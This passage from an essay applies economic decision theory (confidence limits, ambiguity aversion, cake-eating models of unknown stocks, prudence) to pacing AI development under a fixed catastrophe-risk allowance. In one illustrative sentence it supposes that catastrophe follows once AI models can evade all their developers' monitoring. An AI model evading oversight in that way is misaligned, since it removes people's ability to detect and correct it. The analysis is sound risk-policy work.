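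To apply a confidence limit, the planner needs a whole distribution for the risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to produce one. Experts estimate each factor in a path to harm, such as the number of attackers and the chance that each stage of an attack succeeds, and state how unsure they are. A computer then draws many random values from these estimates and combines them into a distribution for the total. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports such distributions for nine kinds of cyberattack. In almost all of them, the uncertainty about annual risk grew as the assumed AI capability increased. No single factor accounted for most of that uncertainty, so learning more about just one would not have narrowed the range much. These models cover lesser harms than the collapse of civilisation, but if the same pattern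 holds for collapse, a confidence limit would tighten as AI advanced, because the high percentiles would rise even if the best guess did not.

A confidence limit ignores how high the hazard is in the 5 percent of cases it leaves out. If the hazard is lognormal, its mean exceeds the 95th percentile once that percentile is more than about 224 times the median, and the confidence limit then permits more activity than a limit on the average risk would. Doubt nearly this wide is plausible for AI. A planner would reach a ratio of about 170 by taking the sceptical forecasters' estimate as the median and the concerned group's as the 95th percentile. It would be safer to require both that the average risk stays within the allowance and that the confidence limit holds.

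### A threshold in the world

An allowance could also be a rough substitute for a real danger point whose location nobody knows, much as a limit on warming can stand in for the temperature at which an ice sheet collapses. For example, catastrophe might follow once models can evade all their developers' monitoring. Below that point, further development would be safe from this danger.

Averages are a poor guide to such a threshold. If the planner knew that the threshold was ten years away at the present pace, society could continue for almost ten years without any risk. If it is equally likely to be five or fifteen years away, the average is still ten, but a planner who continues for ten years accepts a 50 percent chance of catastrophe. An allowance of 1 percent would require stopping before the fifth year.

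An expected-utility planner would slow down here even without a dislike of doubt. Expected utility is linear in the probability of catastrophe, but that probability jumps when activity passes a possible threshold. If harm would appear at once, the planner also learns from passing a level unharmed that the threshold is higher, whereas surviving a small random risk shows almost nothing. The economic problem of eating a cake of unknown size describes this case in full.

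### Disliking unknown odds

Another possible reason to slow down is ambiguity aversion, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones with the same average. It does not depend on a confidence level or a threshold. The standard illustration is a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Bradley and Stefánsson discuss a version in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* in which an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or green in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on drawing a red ball than a black one, but they would also rather bet on black or green than on red or green.

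No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black, while the second implies the reverse, since green counts equally in both of its bets. People seem to choose the bets whose odds they know, which are one in three for red and two in three for black or green.

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a worst-case rule that reproduces these choices. The planner lists every probability distribution that seems possible, calculates an option's expected utility under each, and judges the option by the lowest result. A bet on black might have no chance of winning, so the planner prefers red. A bet on red or green might have only a one in three chance, so the planner prefers black or green.

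For AI, the worst-case planner's decision depends entirely on whose estimates are on the list. The planner would act on the concerned forecasters' estimate, however improbable it seemed, and would stop even sooner if a more pessimistic expert were added.

The smooth model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, avoids this extreme. The planner calculates the expected utility of an option under each candidate distribution, transforms each result with a function φ, and then averages them by how believable each candidate is:

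V = E_μ[φ(E_π[u])].

Here u is the utility of an outcome, π is a candidate distribution and μ gives the planner's belief in each candidate. If φ is a straight line, the result is ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, flattening as utility rises, bad candidates get more weight than μ alone would give them.

The size of the effect depends on how sharply φ bends. Another illustrative calculation uses the project with a risk of 0.25 or 0.75 percent, with utility set at 1 without a catastrophe and 0 with one. It assumes φ(x) = −e^(−αx), where a higher α means more aversion to ambiguity. With α = 10, the planner treats the project as if its risk were 0.503 percent, barely above the average of 0.5 percent. This rises to 0.53 percent with α = 100 and 0.68 percent with α = 1,000, and approaches the worst case of 0.75 percent as α grows. Moderate aversion changes little because both possible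 risks give the planner almost the same expected utility, 0.9975 or 0.9925. Even the worst-case rule would reduce the permitted activity by only a third in this example.

The planner's beliefs about the candidates are also harder to justify for AI than in many other applications. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the smooth model from basic principles of choice and study the special case in which the planner believes that data can reveal the true probabilities. Data cannot reveal the probability of a catastrophe that can happen only once in time to be useful.

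*Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks Under Model Uncertainty Aversion* (Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni, 2017) estimates how much ambiguity aversion matters for climate policy. It uses climate scientists' estimates of how likely a major Atlantic Ocean current is to collapse at different levels of warming. The scientists disagreed widely; at 4°C of warming, three put the chance at 40 percent or more, while some put it at zero. The paper adds this danger to a standard climate model, assumes that a collapse would cost 20 percent of economic output, and calculates how much further society should cut its emissions this century than in the model without a collapse.

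With low aversion to both risk and ambiguity, the best policy cut emissions by a further 15 percent. Raising ambiguity aversion from 1 to 10 on the paper's scale increased this to 19 percent, while the same increase in risk aversion raised it to 32 percent. Ambiguity aversion therefore justified some extra caution, but much less than risk aversion did.

Ambiguity aversion can also favour less caution. Berger and colleagues measure disagreement by the variance of the experts' probabilities. In their baseline case, where the strength of ambiguity aversion does not depend on how well off the planner is, the planner cuts emissions more if doing so reduces disagreement and less if it increases disagreement. Cuts reduced disagreement about the ocean current, since the experts' estimates were closer together for a cooler world.

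The cyberattack models suggest that slower AI progress might also keep society in conditions where estimates of the risk differ less. But experts may disagree more about the risk of a long pause than about the risk of continued development, for instance because they cannot tell whether less careful developers would take the lead. A planner who dislikes ambiguity might then prefer to continue development.

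### Is it rational to dislike unknown odds?

Some economists regard ambiguity aversion as a mistake. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that it leads to absurd behaviour when people make decisions in sequence. Suppose someone facing Ellsberg's urn plans to bet on black or green, and then learns that the ball is not green, which leaves only red and black. Red now has at least a one in three chance, while black may have none, so she wants to switch to red. She can keep to her plan, but then a possibility that has been ruled out affects her choice. Or she can foresee the switch and refuse free information about whether the ball is green. An AI regulator who refused free test results for this reason would be hard to defend.

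Siniscalchi (2009) replies in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* that no basic principle of rationality rules this behaviour out. A planner might want to choose based only on what can still happen, to carry out the plans that seemed best at the start, and to be free to take any attitude to ambiguity. Siniscalchi points out that nobody can fully have all three, and that which to give up is a matter of preference. On his account, someone who declines free information still values it, but values being able to stick to a plan more. Bradley and Stefánsson add that the news about the ball changes the odds. Red had a known chance of one in three before the news, but afterwards its chance lies somewhere between one in three and certainty, depending on how many of the other balls are black. A change of preference can therefore be a reasonable response to the news.

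These replies show that ambiguity aversion is permissible, but not that a government should impose it on citizens who do not share it. Its critics offer a better argument for applying it to AI. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people avoid unknown odds because, in ordinary life, an opponent may have rigged them, and that it is a mistake to carry this habit into a laboratory where nobody has rigged them. They accept that caution is rational when someone can manipulate the odds. AI developers supply much of the evidence about their own models and have commercial reasons to prefer a low estimate of the risk. A regulator who gives extra weight to the pessimistic end of a developer's range may be allowing for this.

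### Should risk already survived count?

The complaint about closed possibilities strengthens the earlier objection that an allowance refills after each risk survived. Economists teach that a sensible person ignores sunk costs, which no later choice can recover, and a risk that society has survived seems similar. If so, the planner's doubt about how much risk society has already taken is irrelevant. Siniscalchi's defence of ambiguity aversion does little to answer this objection, because he shares some of his opponents' misgivings about letting the past influence choices.

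The objection is correct for a single planner with stable aims who cares only about outcomes. If the benefits justify the next 1 percent of risk, they justify it regardless of the risks already taken. But societies do not have stable aims. Each new government may accept a further risk because it gives full weight to the benefits for its own voters and little weight to the loss of later generations. A society can prevent this by fixing the total risk in advance. A fixed total can also make developers compete for a limited amount of risk, instead of each judging its own project in isolation.

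Committing to a fixed total could block a project whose benefits turn out to be far greater than anyone expected. Society could openly raise the total when it has a new reason to, such as a likely cure for a major disease. Surviving the earlier risks would not be a new reason, because a society that set the limit at 1 percent already expected to survive.

Fairness gives another reason to count past risk. Bradley and Stefánsson consider a puzzle that Machina also discusses in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). Someone tosses a coin to decide which of two people should receive a good they cannot share, and the first person wins. If a toss was fair the first time, why not toss again? A second toss would leave the winner with an overall chance of only one in four, and the loser with three in four. The chances each person has already had are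 part of what makes the outcome fair, so they still matter after the coin has landed.

The philosopher Toby Ord applies a similar idea to generations, though he doesn't make this argument about chances. *What is existential security*, a post about his book *The Precipice*, quotes his call for a "strict risk budget over our entire future", which each generation would use sparingly. At a constant risk of 1 percent a century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If each century instead cut the risk by a tenth, to 0.9 percent, then 0.81 percent and so on, humanity would have a better than 90 percent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Risk can therefore continue forever within a finite total, but only if earlier generations leave enough of the budget for later ones.

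Fairness is a stronger reason for a generation to count its own past risks than to make up for those of its predecessors. Suppose two generations agree to share an allowance of 1 percent equally, and the first uses 0.75 percent. Keeping to the total would leave the second with only 0.25 percent, which is unfair because it did nothing wrong. If the second takes its full half, the total rises to 1.25 percent, which is unfair to people born later because their overall chance of existing is lower than it would have been under the agreed allowance. The situation also differs from a coin toss, where the loser has a complaint, because a catastrophe that did not happen leaves no obvious victim. The fairness argument therefore has little force unless one believes that exposing people to danger wrongs them even when they come to no harm.

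Some of the harm from past risks may still be to come. A planner who cares only about the future must count that part of the risk, so doubt about how much risk society has already taken matters even to someone who rejects both the commitment and the argument from fairness.

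## How fast should one eat a cake of unknown size?

In 1976 the economist Murray Kemp asked how fast someone should eat a cake of unknown size, with mineral deposits in mind. A company that pumps oil too fast may run out while it still has customers, but pumping too slowly delays its income. Kemp later summarized the answer in Kemp and Long (2007), *Extracting Several Resource Deposits of Unknown Size*, writing that someone who does not know how much is left "must proceed with caution". With beliefs like those in the running example, doubt about the remainder cuts initial spending by a quarter to a half. The caution later fades, for a reason that makes sense for oil but not for a risk allowance.

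### Kemp's problem

Suppose that society spends q percentage points of its allowance a year, and that Q is the total it has spent from now on. Let p(Q) be the chance that the remainder is larger than Q, u(q) the yearly benefit from spending q, and δ the discount rate. The planner chooses q for every future year to maximise

∫ e^(−δt) · u(q) · p(Q) dt.

The planner adds up the benefits of all future years, giving later years less weight and multiplying each year's benefit by the chance that the stock has lasted until then. Once the stock is gone, the benefits are zero.

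The examples use u(q) = q^0.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent a year. With a square root, quadrupling the spending only doubles the benefit, so the planner prefers to spread spending out over time. Discounting favors spending sooner, since a benefit 23 years from now counts for half as much as the same benefit today. The examples also assume a constant, known hazard per unit of AI development, so spending twice as much of the allowance means doing twice as much development.

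### How spending should change over time

Kumar (2005), in *How to eat a cake of unknown size*, turns Kemp's problem into an equation for the growth rate of spending:

q̇/q = [φ(q) · h(Q) − δ] / ε(q).

The left side is the growth rate of spending, so −0.06 means spending falls by about 6 percent a year. On the right, the discount rate δ makes spending fall over time, because an impatient planner wants the benefits early.

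The depletion hazard, h(Q), is the chance that the stock ends with the next unit consumed, given that it has lasted so far. It is not the hazard of catastrophe. If the planner is sure that at least 0.1 points remain, the depletion hazard is zero until society has spent them.

The term φ(q) = u(q)/u′(q) − q measures what is at stake if the stock ends, where u′ is the benefit of one more unit. A planner who is unsure how large the stock is has one reason to consume that unit now and one reason to save it. The reason to consume it now is that a unit saved for later may turn out not to exist, which explains the −q. The reason to save it is that consuming it brings forward the moment when the stock may end, and with it the loss of the whole yearly benefit u, which is worth u/u′ units of the stock. This second effect is always larger because the early units bring more benefit than the last one,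 so doubt about the stock shifts consumption towards the future.

ε(q) = −q·u″(q)/u′(q) measures how sharply the benefit curve bends. A planner with a high ε dislikes uneven spending and responds less to both impatience and doubt. ε is also the usual measure of risk aversion.

For the square root, φ(q) is simply q and ε is one half, so the equation becomes

q̇/q = 2 · [q · h(Q) − δ].

### Three possible remainders

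A planner who knows that the remainder is exactly 0.5 percent faces no depletion hazard until the very end, so spending falls by 6 percent a year. A stream that starts at q₀ and shrinks at that rate adds up to q₀/0.06. Setting this equal to 0.5 gives q₀ = 0.03, so the planner spends 0.03 percentage points in the first year. Even with no uncertainty about the remainder, this is well below the present pace of 0.05 points a year assumed in the running example.

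Now suppose the remainder follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.5 percentage points. Small remainders are the most likely, but there is no upper limit. Because this distribution is memoryless, the planner expects another 0.5 points on average however much society has already spent, as long as some of the stock is left. The depletion hazard is constant at one divided by the mean, or 2 per percentage point.

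Since the outlook never changes, neither does the best rate of spending. As Kumar recounts, Loury (1978), in *The Optimal Exploitation of an Unknown Reserve*, showed that constant spending is best if and only if the distribution is exponential, and Richard Gilbert found the rate for power functions such as the square root. Here it is the discount rate times the mean stock:

q = 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015 percentage points a year.

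That is half of what the planner with a known stock spends at the start. The average time until the stock runs out is 33 years whether the mean stock is 0.5 percent or 5 percent, because a planner who expects ten times as much spends ten times as fast.

Exponential beliefs cannot be quite right for a risk allowance. They leave a 14 percent chance that the remainder is more than 1 percent, but a society that announced a total of 1 percent cannot have more than that left. A uniform distribution between 0 and 1 percent respects the limit and has the same mean. If the stock has lasted until society has spent Q, the rest lies somewhere between 0 and 1 − Q, all values being equally likely, so the depletion hazard is

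h(Q) = 1 / (1 − Q).

The solution for this case is derived here from Kumar's equation. Try a rule under which society always spends a fixed fraction k of the largest possible remainder, q = k(1 − Q). Each unit spent lowers the rate by k units, so spending falls at the rate k. Putting this into the equation gives

−k = 2(k − 0.03), and therefore k = 0.02.

Each year, the planner spends 2 percent of the largest amount that could still be left. Spending starts at 0.02 percentage points in the first year and falls by 2 percent a year.

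The decline follows from the announced total. When society has spent 0.5 points, the chance that the next 0.01 points will exhaust the stock is 2 percent, and when it has spent 0.9 points, the chance is 10 percent. At each moment, spending would hold steady at the rate δ/h, where doubt and impatience balance. That rate falls towards zero as the depletion hazard rises. A planner who foresees this spends at a lower rate than δ/h and slows down throughout. Kumar proves more generally that if the stock has an upper limit and the depletion hazard rises without bound as spending approaches that limit, the best rate of spending declines continuously to zero.

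Without an upper limit on the stock, spending can eventually rise instead. If the planner thinks the stock may be enormous, each unit found can make a huge stock more likely, which lowers the depletion hazard. Kumar considers this realistic only for stocks of unbounded size. An announced allowance sets an upper limit, so it rules this out.

Whether spending ever stops depends on how valuable the first bit of activity is. If value is the square root of activity, the first bit is infinitely valuable per unit, so spending shrinks forever without reaching zero. If people could do without new AI development at a finite loss, spending would end on a definite date. Kumar shows this for bounded stocks with a rising depletion hazard. In *How long to eat a cake of unknown size*, Kumar (2002) had already proved a similar result for stocks that can take only a few values, and found that uncertainty generally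 leads the planner to make the stock last longer.

### A shortcut for the first year

A quicker way to find the starting rate is to use the certainty-equivalent stock, which is the known stock worth exactly as much to the planner as the uncertain one. For power functions such as the square root, Kumar's proofs imply that the planner should start at the same rate as if the certainty-equivalent stock were known to be there. Hoel, in *Resource extraction uncertainty and learning*, similarly finds that more uncertainty leaves the initial extraction rate unchanged if average utility stays the same. A planner with a known stock should spend 6 percent of it in the first year. The exponential remainder has a starting rate of 0.015, which is 6 percent of 0.25, so it is worth as much as a known 0.25 percent. The uniform remainder is worth as much as a known 0.33 percent.

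For the square root, the certainty-equivalent stock has a simple formula, again derived here. The expected benefit in any year is p·√q, which equals √(p²·q). A unit of stock that exists with probability p therefore counts as p² units of certain stock, and the total is

certainty-equivalent stock = ∫ p(Q)² dQ.

A unit with an even chance of existing is worth a quarter of a certain one. Since p² is also the chance that two independent draws are both larger than Q, the certainty-equivalent stock is the average of the smaller of two independent draws from the planner's beliefs. Adding up p instead of p² would give the mean, so the certainty-equivalent stock is below the mean whenever the planner has any doubt. For the same mean, it falls as small remainders become more likely.

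The formula also covers the running example, in which the remainder is either 0.25 or 0.75 percent with equal probability. Kemp and Long analyse a deposit of this kind, with a layer of known size above one that may not exist. The first 0.25 points are certain. The other 0.5 points have an even chance of existing, so they count as 0.125. The certainty-equivalent stock is therefore 0.375 percent, and the starting rate is 0.0225 points a year.

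Spending then falls for about 18 years, reaching 0.0075 points a year when society has used up the part of the stock that was certain. At that moment the planner learns whether another 0.5 points are left. If they are, spending jumps fourfold to 0.03 points a year. If not, it stops.

| Planner's beliefs about the remainder | Certainty-equivalent stock | Starting rate, points a year | Rate after 20 years, if the stock has lasted | Chance that it has run out by then |
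|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.030 | 0.009 | 0% |
| 0.25% or 0.75% | 0.375% | 0.0225 | 0.027 | 50% |
| Uniform, 0 to 1% | 0.33% | 0.020 | 0.013 | 33% |
| Exponential, mean 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 45% |

### Caution does not last

After 20 years, every planner in the table who is unsure of the stock's size is spending faster than the one who knows it. Gilbert noticed this for exponential beliefs. For power functions, Kumar extends it to any distribution whose depletion hazard only rises or only falls. The unsure planner is then more cautious than someone with a known stock of the same mean only during a finite first phase, if at all.

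In the exponential case, spending on the known-stock path falls below 0.015 points a year after about 11.6 years. With uniform beliefs, the two paths cross after about 10 years. Total spending on the unknown-stock path takes longer to catch up, about 27 years in the exponential case and 24 in the uniform one.

This is because the planner holds back stock at the start in case there is little of it. If the stock lasts, there is more than the planner had counted on, and the extra goes into later years. Judged at the outset, the chance that the stock will have run out by the time the planner stops being the more cautious one is considerable, at 29 percent with exponential beliefs and 18 percent with uniform ones. An oil company that reaches that point can disregard this chance, because it can see that oil is still flowing.

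### An overspent allowance gives no sign

A society notices nothing when it has used up its risk allowance, so it never gets the reassurance that an oil company gets from finding it can still pump oil. Loury assumed that the planner learns about the stock only by consuming it, not by exploring. This assumption simplifies the oil problem, but it would leave a planner who is spending a risk allowance with almost nothing to learn from.

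Suppose that society has spent 0.3 points of an expected 0.5, which leaves 0.2 on average. It may have nothing left, or it may have already overspent. An oil company that had extracted the same amount from a field that still produces would expect another 0.5 points' worth if its beliefs were exponential, and 0.35 if they were uniform.

The best plan in Kemp's problem stays the same when nobody can see the stock run out. Kemp's formula multiplies each year's benefit by the chance that the stock has lasted, so spending after it runs out is worth nothing but does no harm. The best plan is therefore to carry on as if the stock had lasted, because the plan makes no difference if it has not. This would be sensible for someone pumping a well that might be dry.

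It is a bad rule for a risk allowance. In the case with two possible remainders, the planner would quadruple spending after 18 years without having learned anything, just when there is an even chance that the allowance is gone. If it is gone, the next ten years would add another 0.23 percentage points and bring the total risk to 1.23 percent.

The slow start seems the safer part to carry over. A planner could treat the certainty-equivalent stock as the actual remainder, spend 6 percent of what is left each year, and speed up only in response to real evidence. With uniform beliefs, total spending would then never exceed 0.33 percent, but the chance of eventually overspending would still be one in three. This is because the certainty-equivalent stock is set by weighing benefits against the risk of running out, without any confidence limit. A planner who must be 95 percent sure of staying within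 the allowance could spend only 0.05 percentage points in total, which society would spend in about two and a half years on the uniform path.

A reliable measure of the risk already taken would remove much of the problem. Pindyck (1980), in *Uncertainty and Exhaustible Resource Markets*, compares a producer who does not know the size of the reserves to the driver of a car without a fuel gauge. In Pindyck's own model, by contrast, reserves rise and fall at random but producers always know their current size. If extraction costs are constant, the price then rises on average exactly as it would under certainty. The need for caution comes from not knowing the present stock, since a planner who can see the stock change has time to adjust. The forecasts and risk ratings available for AI are too rough to provide a reliable measure of the risk already taken.

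Kemp and Long find that an oil company may benefit from exhausting the top of a deposit sooner, because it then learns what lies underneath. That argument doesn't support spending a risk allowance faster, since society would learn nothing by reaching the end of the part it is certain of. Experiments and safety tests may teach something about the hazard, but that information comes from the tests, not from using up the allowance.

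### Running out of cake is not a catastrophe

Someone who finishes the cake has none left but is otherwise unharmed, whereas a society that exceeds its allowance keeps the benefits of AI and adds to the danger. Kemp's formula accounts for neither. The continuing benefits are a reason to spend more, and the added danger is a reason to spend less. Which matters more depends on how bad it is to exceed the limit, and we can't work that out from the cake-eating problem.

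The problem fits better if the stock is the amount of activity left before a real danger point, like the threshold described earlier, and if disaster follows at once. Vislie (2017) studies the extraction of a resource that can trigger a climate tipping point, and finds conditions very similar to Loury's. The main difference is a term for how well off society is after the event. Extraction risks environmental damage as well as leaving less of the resource, so it should be slower than it would be without that risk.

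A calculation in the same spirit, though not Vislie's, shows how large this difference can be. Suppose that the distance to the danger point follows an exponential distribution with depletion hazard γ. If the catastrophe destroys only the benefits of AI, the planner chooses the rate q that maximises

√q / (δ + γq),

the yearly benefit divided by the discount rate plus the yearly chance of disaster. This gives Loury's constant rate, at which the chance of disaster is 3 percent a year. An oil company might accept a 3 percent chance each year that its field runs dry. A society that took the same chance with its survival would use up an allowance of 1 percent in about four months.

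If the catastrophe also destroys everything else that people value, worth b a year, the numerator becomes b + √q. When b equals the benefits of AI at the original rate, the best rate falls to about 17 percent of the original. When b is ten times those benefits, the best rate falls to about 0.25 percent of the original, and the chance of disaster falls to 0.0075 percent a year. An allowance of 1 percent would then last for more than a century. In this example, the size of the loss affects the best rate far more than doubt about the size of the stock does.

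The danger point may also be impossible to see. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) models a tipping point at an unknown location. Passing it raises the chance of a catastrophe from zero to a fixed rate, but does not cause one immediately. In one numerical example, there is a 90 percent chance that the planner has already passed the tipping point. Otherwise, it lies a known distance ahead.

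A planner who was certain that the tipping point lay ahead would begin with activity at about 30 percent of the level they would choose if they ignored the danger. A planner who thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the tipping point has already been passed begins at about 93 percent, because there is probably little left to protect. After five years without a catastrophe, this second planner becomes the more careful of the two. The example assumes that catastrophes arrive at a rate of one a year past the tipping point, so five safe years cut the chance that it has been passed from 90 percent to about 6 percent. With AI hazards of a fraction of a percent a year, surviving five years would not provide that reassurance, and the early recklessness could go on for a very long time.

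Guillouet and Martimort also compare this planner with one who notices immediately after passing the tipping point, which they liken to Loury's case. The planner who would notice stays cautious up to the furthest place the tipping point could be, while the one who cannot notice gives up caution just before that place because they are almost sure it is too late.

Liski and Salanié's *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (2026), a newer version of their paper on delayed disasters, extends Kemp's problem to a carbon budget that society may already have exceeded without knowing it. A planner who suspects past overspending becomes bolder or more careful depending on how much cutting back would reduce the damage from a catastrophe already on its way. If it would help little, a stronger suspicion leads to more total emissions, and above a critical level of suspicion the planner emits without limit.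 If it would help enough and the suspicion is strong, the planner first reduces the stock of past emissions, then lets it return to its old level once enough time has passed without a disaster.

Both cases have counterparts in AI. If a hidden flaw in today's models would end in extinction whatever people did, holding back would not reduce the harm. If the flaw would instead disable the systems that depend on AI, a society that had kept hospitals and power grids independent of AI would suffer less.

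The fatalism in these models depends on a single danger point, beyond which further activity triggers nothing new, so it does not apply to an allowance for total probability. Under an allowance, another 0.05 points of risk add the same danger whether society has already taken 0.25 points or 0.75. A society that suspects it has exceeded its allowance therefore has no reason to treat further risk as harmless.

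### Low discount rates and deadlines

All the starting rates above are proportional to the discount rate. At a discount rate of 0.1 percent a year instead of 3, a planner with a known remainder of 0.5 percent would begin at 0.001 points a year, one with uniform beliefs at 0.00067, and one with exponential beliefs at 0.0005. Uncertainty about the remainder lowers the starting rate by the same fraction as before. But the cautious phase in the exponential case now lasts about 347 years instead of 11.6, so the later relaxation hardly matters to anyone making decisions today.

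Without discounting, future people's benefits count as much as our own. If there is also no end date, there is no best plan, because spending more slowly always gives a larger total benefit. For example, spending 0.5 points evenly over 400 years gives twice the total benefit of spending them over 100, and a longer period would give still more. One way to avoid this problem is to assume that people need some minimum level of consumption. Kumar credits the economist Tjalling Koopmans with showing that, under this assumption, discounting makes a known stock run out sooner.

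An allowance for a stated period has an end date, which solves the problem but changes the shape of the path. Suppose the period is fifty years, the planner does not discount, and unspent risk is worth nothing afterwards. With a known remainder of 0.5 percent, the planner spends 0.01 points every year. With uniform beliefs, the same method as before gives a starting rate of 0.0067 points a year, again a third lower. Spending then rises instead of falling. It passes 0.01 points a year after about 23 years and grows without limit as the deadline approaches, until society has spent the largest remainder it could have had.

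An announced total implies declining spending only if the future after the period has value. A regulator who set a new allowance every fifty years could avoid a rush to spend the remainder at the end of each period by letting society carry unspent risk into the next.

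## Does risk aversion slow spending?

In Kemp's problem, doubt about the stock slows spending at first because the benefit curve flattens. That flattening also measures risk aversion, but risk aversion does not always slow the spending of an uncertain allowance. It can also leave spending unchanged or speed it up, depending on what is uncertain and on how the planner feels about uneven spending over time.

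### Risk aversion and prudence

The simplest case has two periods. The planner chooses first-period spending, q₁, without knowing the remainder, R. An audit then reveals R, and society spends whatever is left in the second period. There is no discounting, and for now q₁ may not exceed the smallest possible remainder. The planner maximises

u(q₁) + E[u(R − q₁)],

where u is the benefit of spending and E is the average over the possible remainders. At the best plan, moving a little spending from one period to the other gains nothing, so

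u′(q₁) = E[u′(R − q₁)].

The left side is the benefit of the last unit spent now. The right side is the average benefit of that unit if the planner saves it.

A planner who knows that the remainder is 0.5 percent spends 0.25 points in each period. In the running example, the remainder is instead 0.25 or 0.75 percent with equal probability. If u is the logarithm of spending, the benefit of the last unit spent is one divided by the amount spent. A planner who spends 0.2 points at first will have either 0.05 or 0.55 points left. The last unit saved is then worth 20 or 1.8, an average of 10.9, compared with 3.3 if 0.3 points were certain to be left. Because a shortage raises the value of a saved unit by much more than an equal surplus lowers it, the planner saves more than when the remainder is known.

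The condition becomes

1/q₁ = ½ · [1/(0.25 − q₁) + 1/(0.75 − q₁)],

which simplifies to 2q₁² − 1.5q₁ + 0.1875 = 0. The solution within the permitted range is q₁ ≈ 0.158 points, 37 percent less than the planner would spend if the remainder were known. The second period gets either 0.092 or 0.592 points.

This result depends on the shape of marginal utility, u′. Emmerling (2015), in *Uncertainty and Natural Resources*, gives the general rule for a resource that cannot run out in the first period. Uncertainty lowers first-period spending, whatever the distribution of the remainder, if and only if marginal utility is convex (u‴ > 0). Hayne Leland and Agnar Sandmo found the corresponding rule for household saving around 1970. Kimball (1989), in *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large*, named the property behind convex marginal utility prudence and described it as "the propensity to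 prepare and forearm oneself in the face of uncertainty". Risk aversion, by contrast, is how much someone dislikes uncertainty and would avoid it if they could.

Risk aversion alone does not make a planner spend more slowly. Suppose the benefit is quadratic, u(q) = 2q − q². The curve flattens as spending rises, so the planner is risk-averse, and uncertainty about the remainder lowers the expected total benefit by about 7 percent. But marginal utility is a straight line, so its average over the two possible remainders equals its value at the mean remainder. The planner therefore spends 0.25 points in the first period, exactly as if the remainder were known to be 0.5 percent. The planner would benefit from an audit before the first period, but has no reason to spend more slowly without one.

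Kimball also measures how strong the effect is. For a small risk, the planner acts as if the stock were smaller by

½ · variance · (−u‴/u″).

The last factor is the degree of prudence, which for a logarithm is 2 divided by the average amount left for later. In the example, the variance is 0.0625 and the average amount left is 0.342 points, so the formula gives 0.183. The planner acts as if the remainder were a known 0.317 percent and spends half of it. The formula is generally an approximation, but it is exact for a logarithm and two equally likely remainders.

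Prudence is usually a reasonable assumption for money. Kimball shows that people whose risk aversion falls as they get richer must be prudent, and most economists think risk aversion falls with wealth. The benefits of AI development could follow a different curve. If society does the most valuable work first and the value of further work drops steeply and then levels off, marginal benefit is convex and the planner should hold some of the allowance back. If many projects are about equally valuable, marginal benefit is nearly flat and prudence gives the planner little reason to hold back. If most of the value comes only after a large investment, as with a major medical breakthrough, the planner might not even be risk-averse over that range.

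### When the allowance could run out early

So far the planner could spend only the amount certain to be there. Emmerling drops this restriction, and prudence then no longer guarantees caution. Suppose the remainder is equally likely to be zero or 1 percent, and that having nothing to spend is bad but not infinitely bad. If the remainder is zero, the plan makes no difference. The planner therefore plans only for the 1 percent case and spends 0.5 percentage points in the first period, twice as much as if the remainder were known to be 0.5 percent. Emmerling calls this the "doomsday anyway effect".

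The doomsday anyway effect also changes the quadratic example. Once the planner may exceed 0.25 points, the best first-period spending is 0.375 points, 50 percent more than under certainty. If the remainder turns out to be 0.25 points, society uses it all in the first period and has none for the second. But with a risk allowance, nothing would stop society at 0.25 points. It would take the full 0.375 points of risk and exceed its limit, so the effect is no reason to spend the allowance faster.

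Emmerling finds that risk aversion alone slows spending when there are many periods and some discounting, which explains why prudence played no part in Kemp's problem. Emmerling states this for almost every period, which is too strong, because a planner who does not know the stock can later spend faster than one who does. The claim holds for the starting rate when benefits follow a power function.

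With logarithmic benefits, the planner holds back because a second period with no AI development would be infinitely bad. A society that could do without new AI development fairly easily would have little such reason to hold back, however much it feared catastrophe.

### One number for two attitudes

In an ordinary utility function, a single number, the curvature of u, measures both how much the planner dislikes gambles (risk aversion) and how much the planner dislikes spending a lot in one period and little in another (a wish to smooth consumption over time). A planner could easily have one of these attitudes strongly and the other weakly.

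Using one number for both dislike of risk and concern about timing gives odd results. If benefits follow a power function, the cut in first-period spending in the running example rises from 25 percent for very slight curvature towards 50 percent for extreme curvature. Even a planner who barely minds risk cuts first-period spending by a quarter, because slight curvature also means the planner hardly cares when the spending happens. A weak dislike of risk can then delay a lot of spending.

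Kimball and Weil (2003), in *Precautionary Saving and Consumption Smoothing Across Time and Possibilities*, separate the two. Their planner first converts the uncertain second period into the certain amount that would be equally good, using one curve for risk. The planner then compares the two periods using another curve for smoothing. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily the planner moves spending over time. With an elasticity of 2, for example, a planner who gains 1 percent on each unit saved raises later spending by about 2 percent relative to earlier spending. When both attitudes are constant, the strength of the motive to save is

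risk aversion × (1 + elasticity of substitution).

The table applies this model to the running example. The figures are calculations made for this example and do not come from the paper.

| Risk aversion | Elasticity of substitution | First-period spending, points | Cut compared with a known remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.250 | none |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.172 | 31% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.158 | 37% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.138 | 45% |
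| 2 | 1 | 0.134 | 47% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.125 | 50% |

In the table, more risk aversion makes the planner more cautious, while a stronger wish for smooth spending (a lower elasticity) makes the planner less cautious. A planner who wants similar spending in both periods is reluctant to cut heavily in the first for the sake of the second. With an elasticity of 1, the cut cannot exceed 50 percent, which is the cut a planner would make if the remainder were certain to be 0.25 percent. A higher elasticity allows a larger cut. If risk aversion and the elasticity are both 2, for example, the planner spends about 0.113 points, a cut of 55 percent, though extreme risk aversion brings the cut back towards 50 percent.

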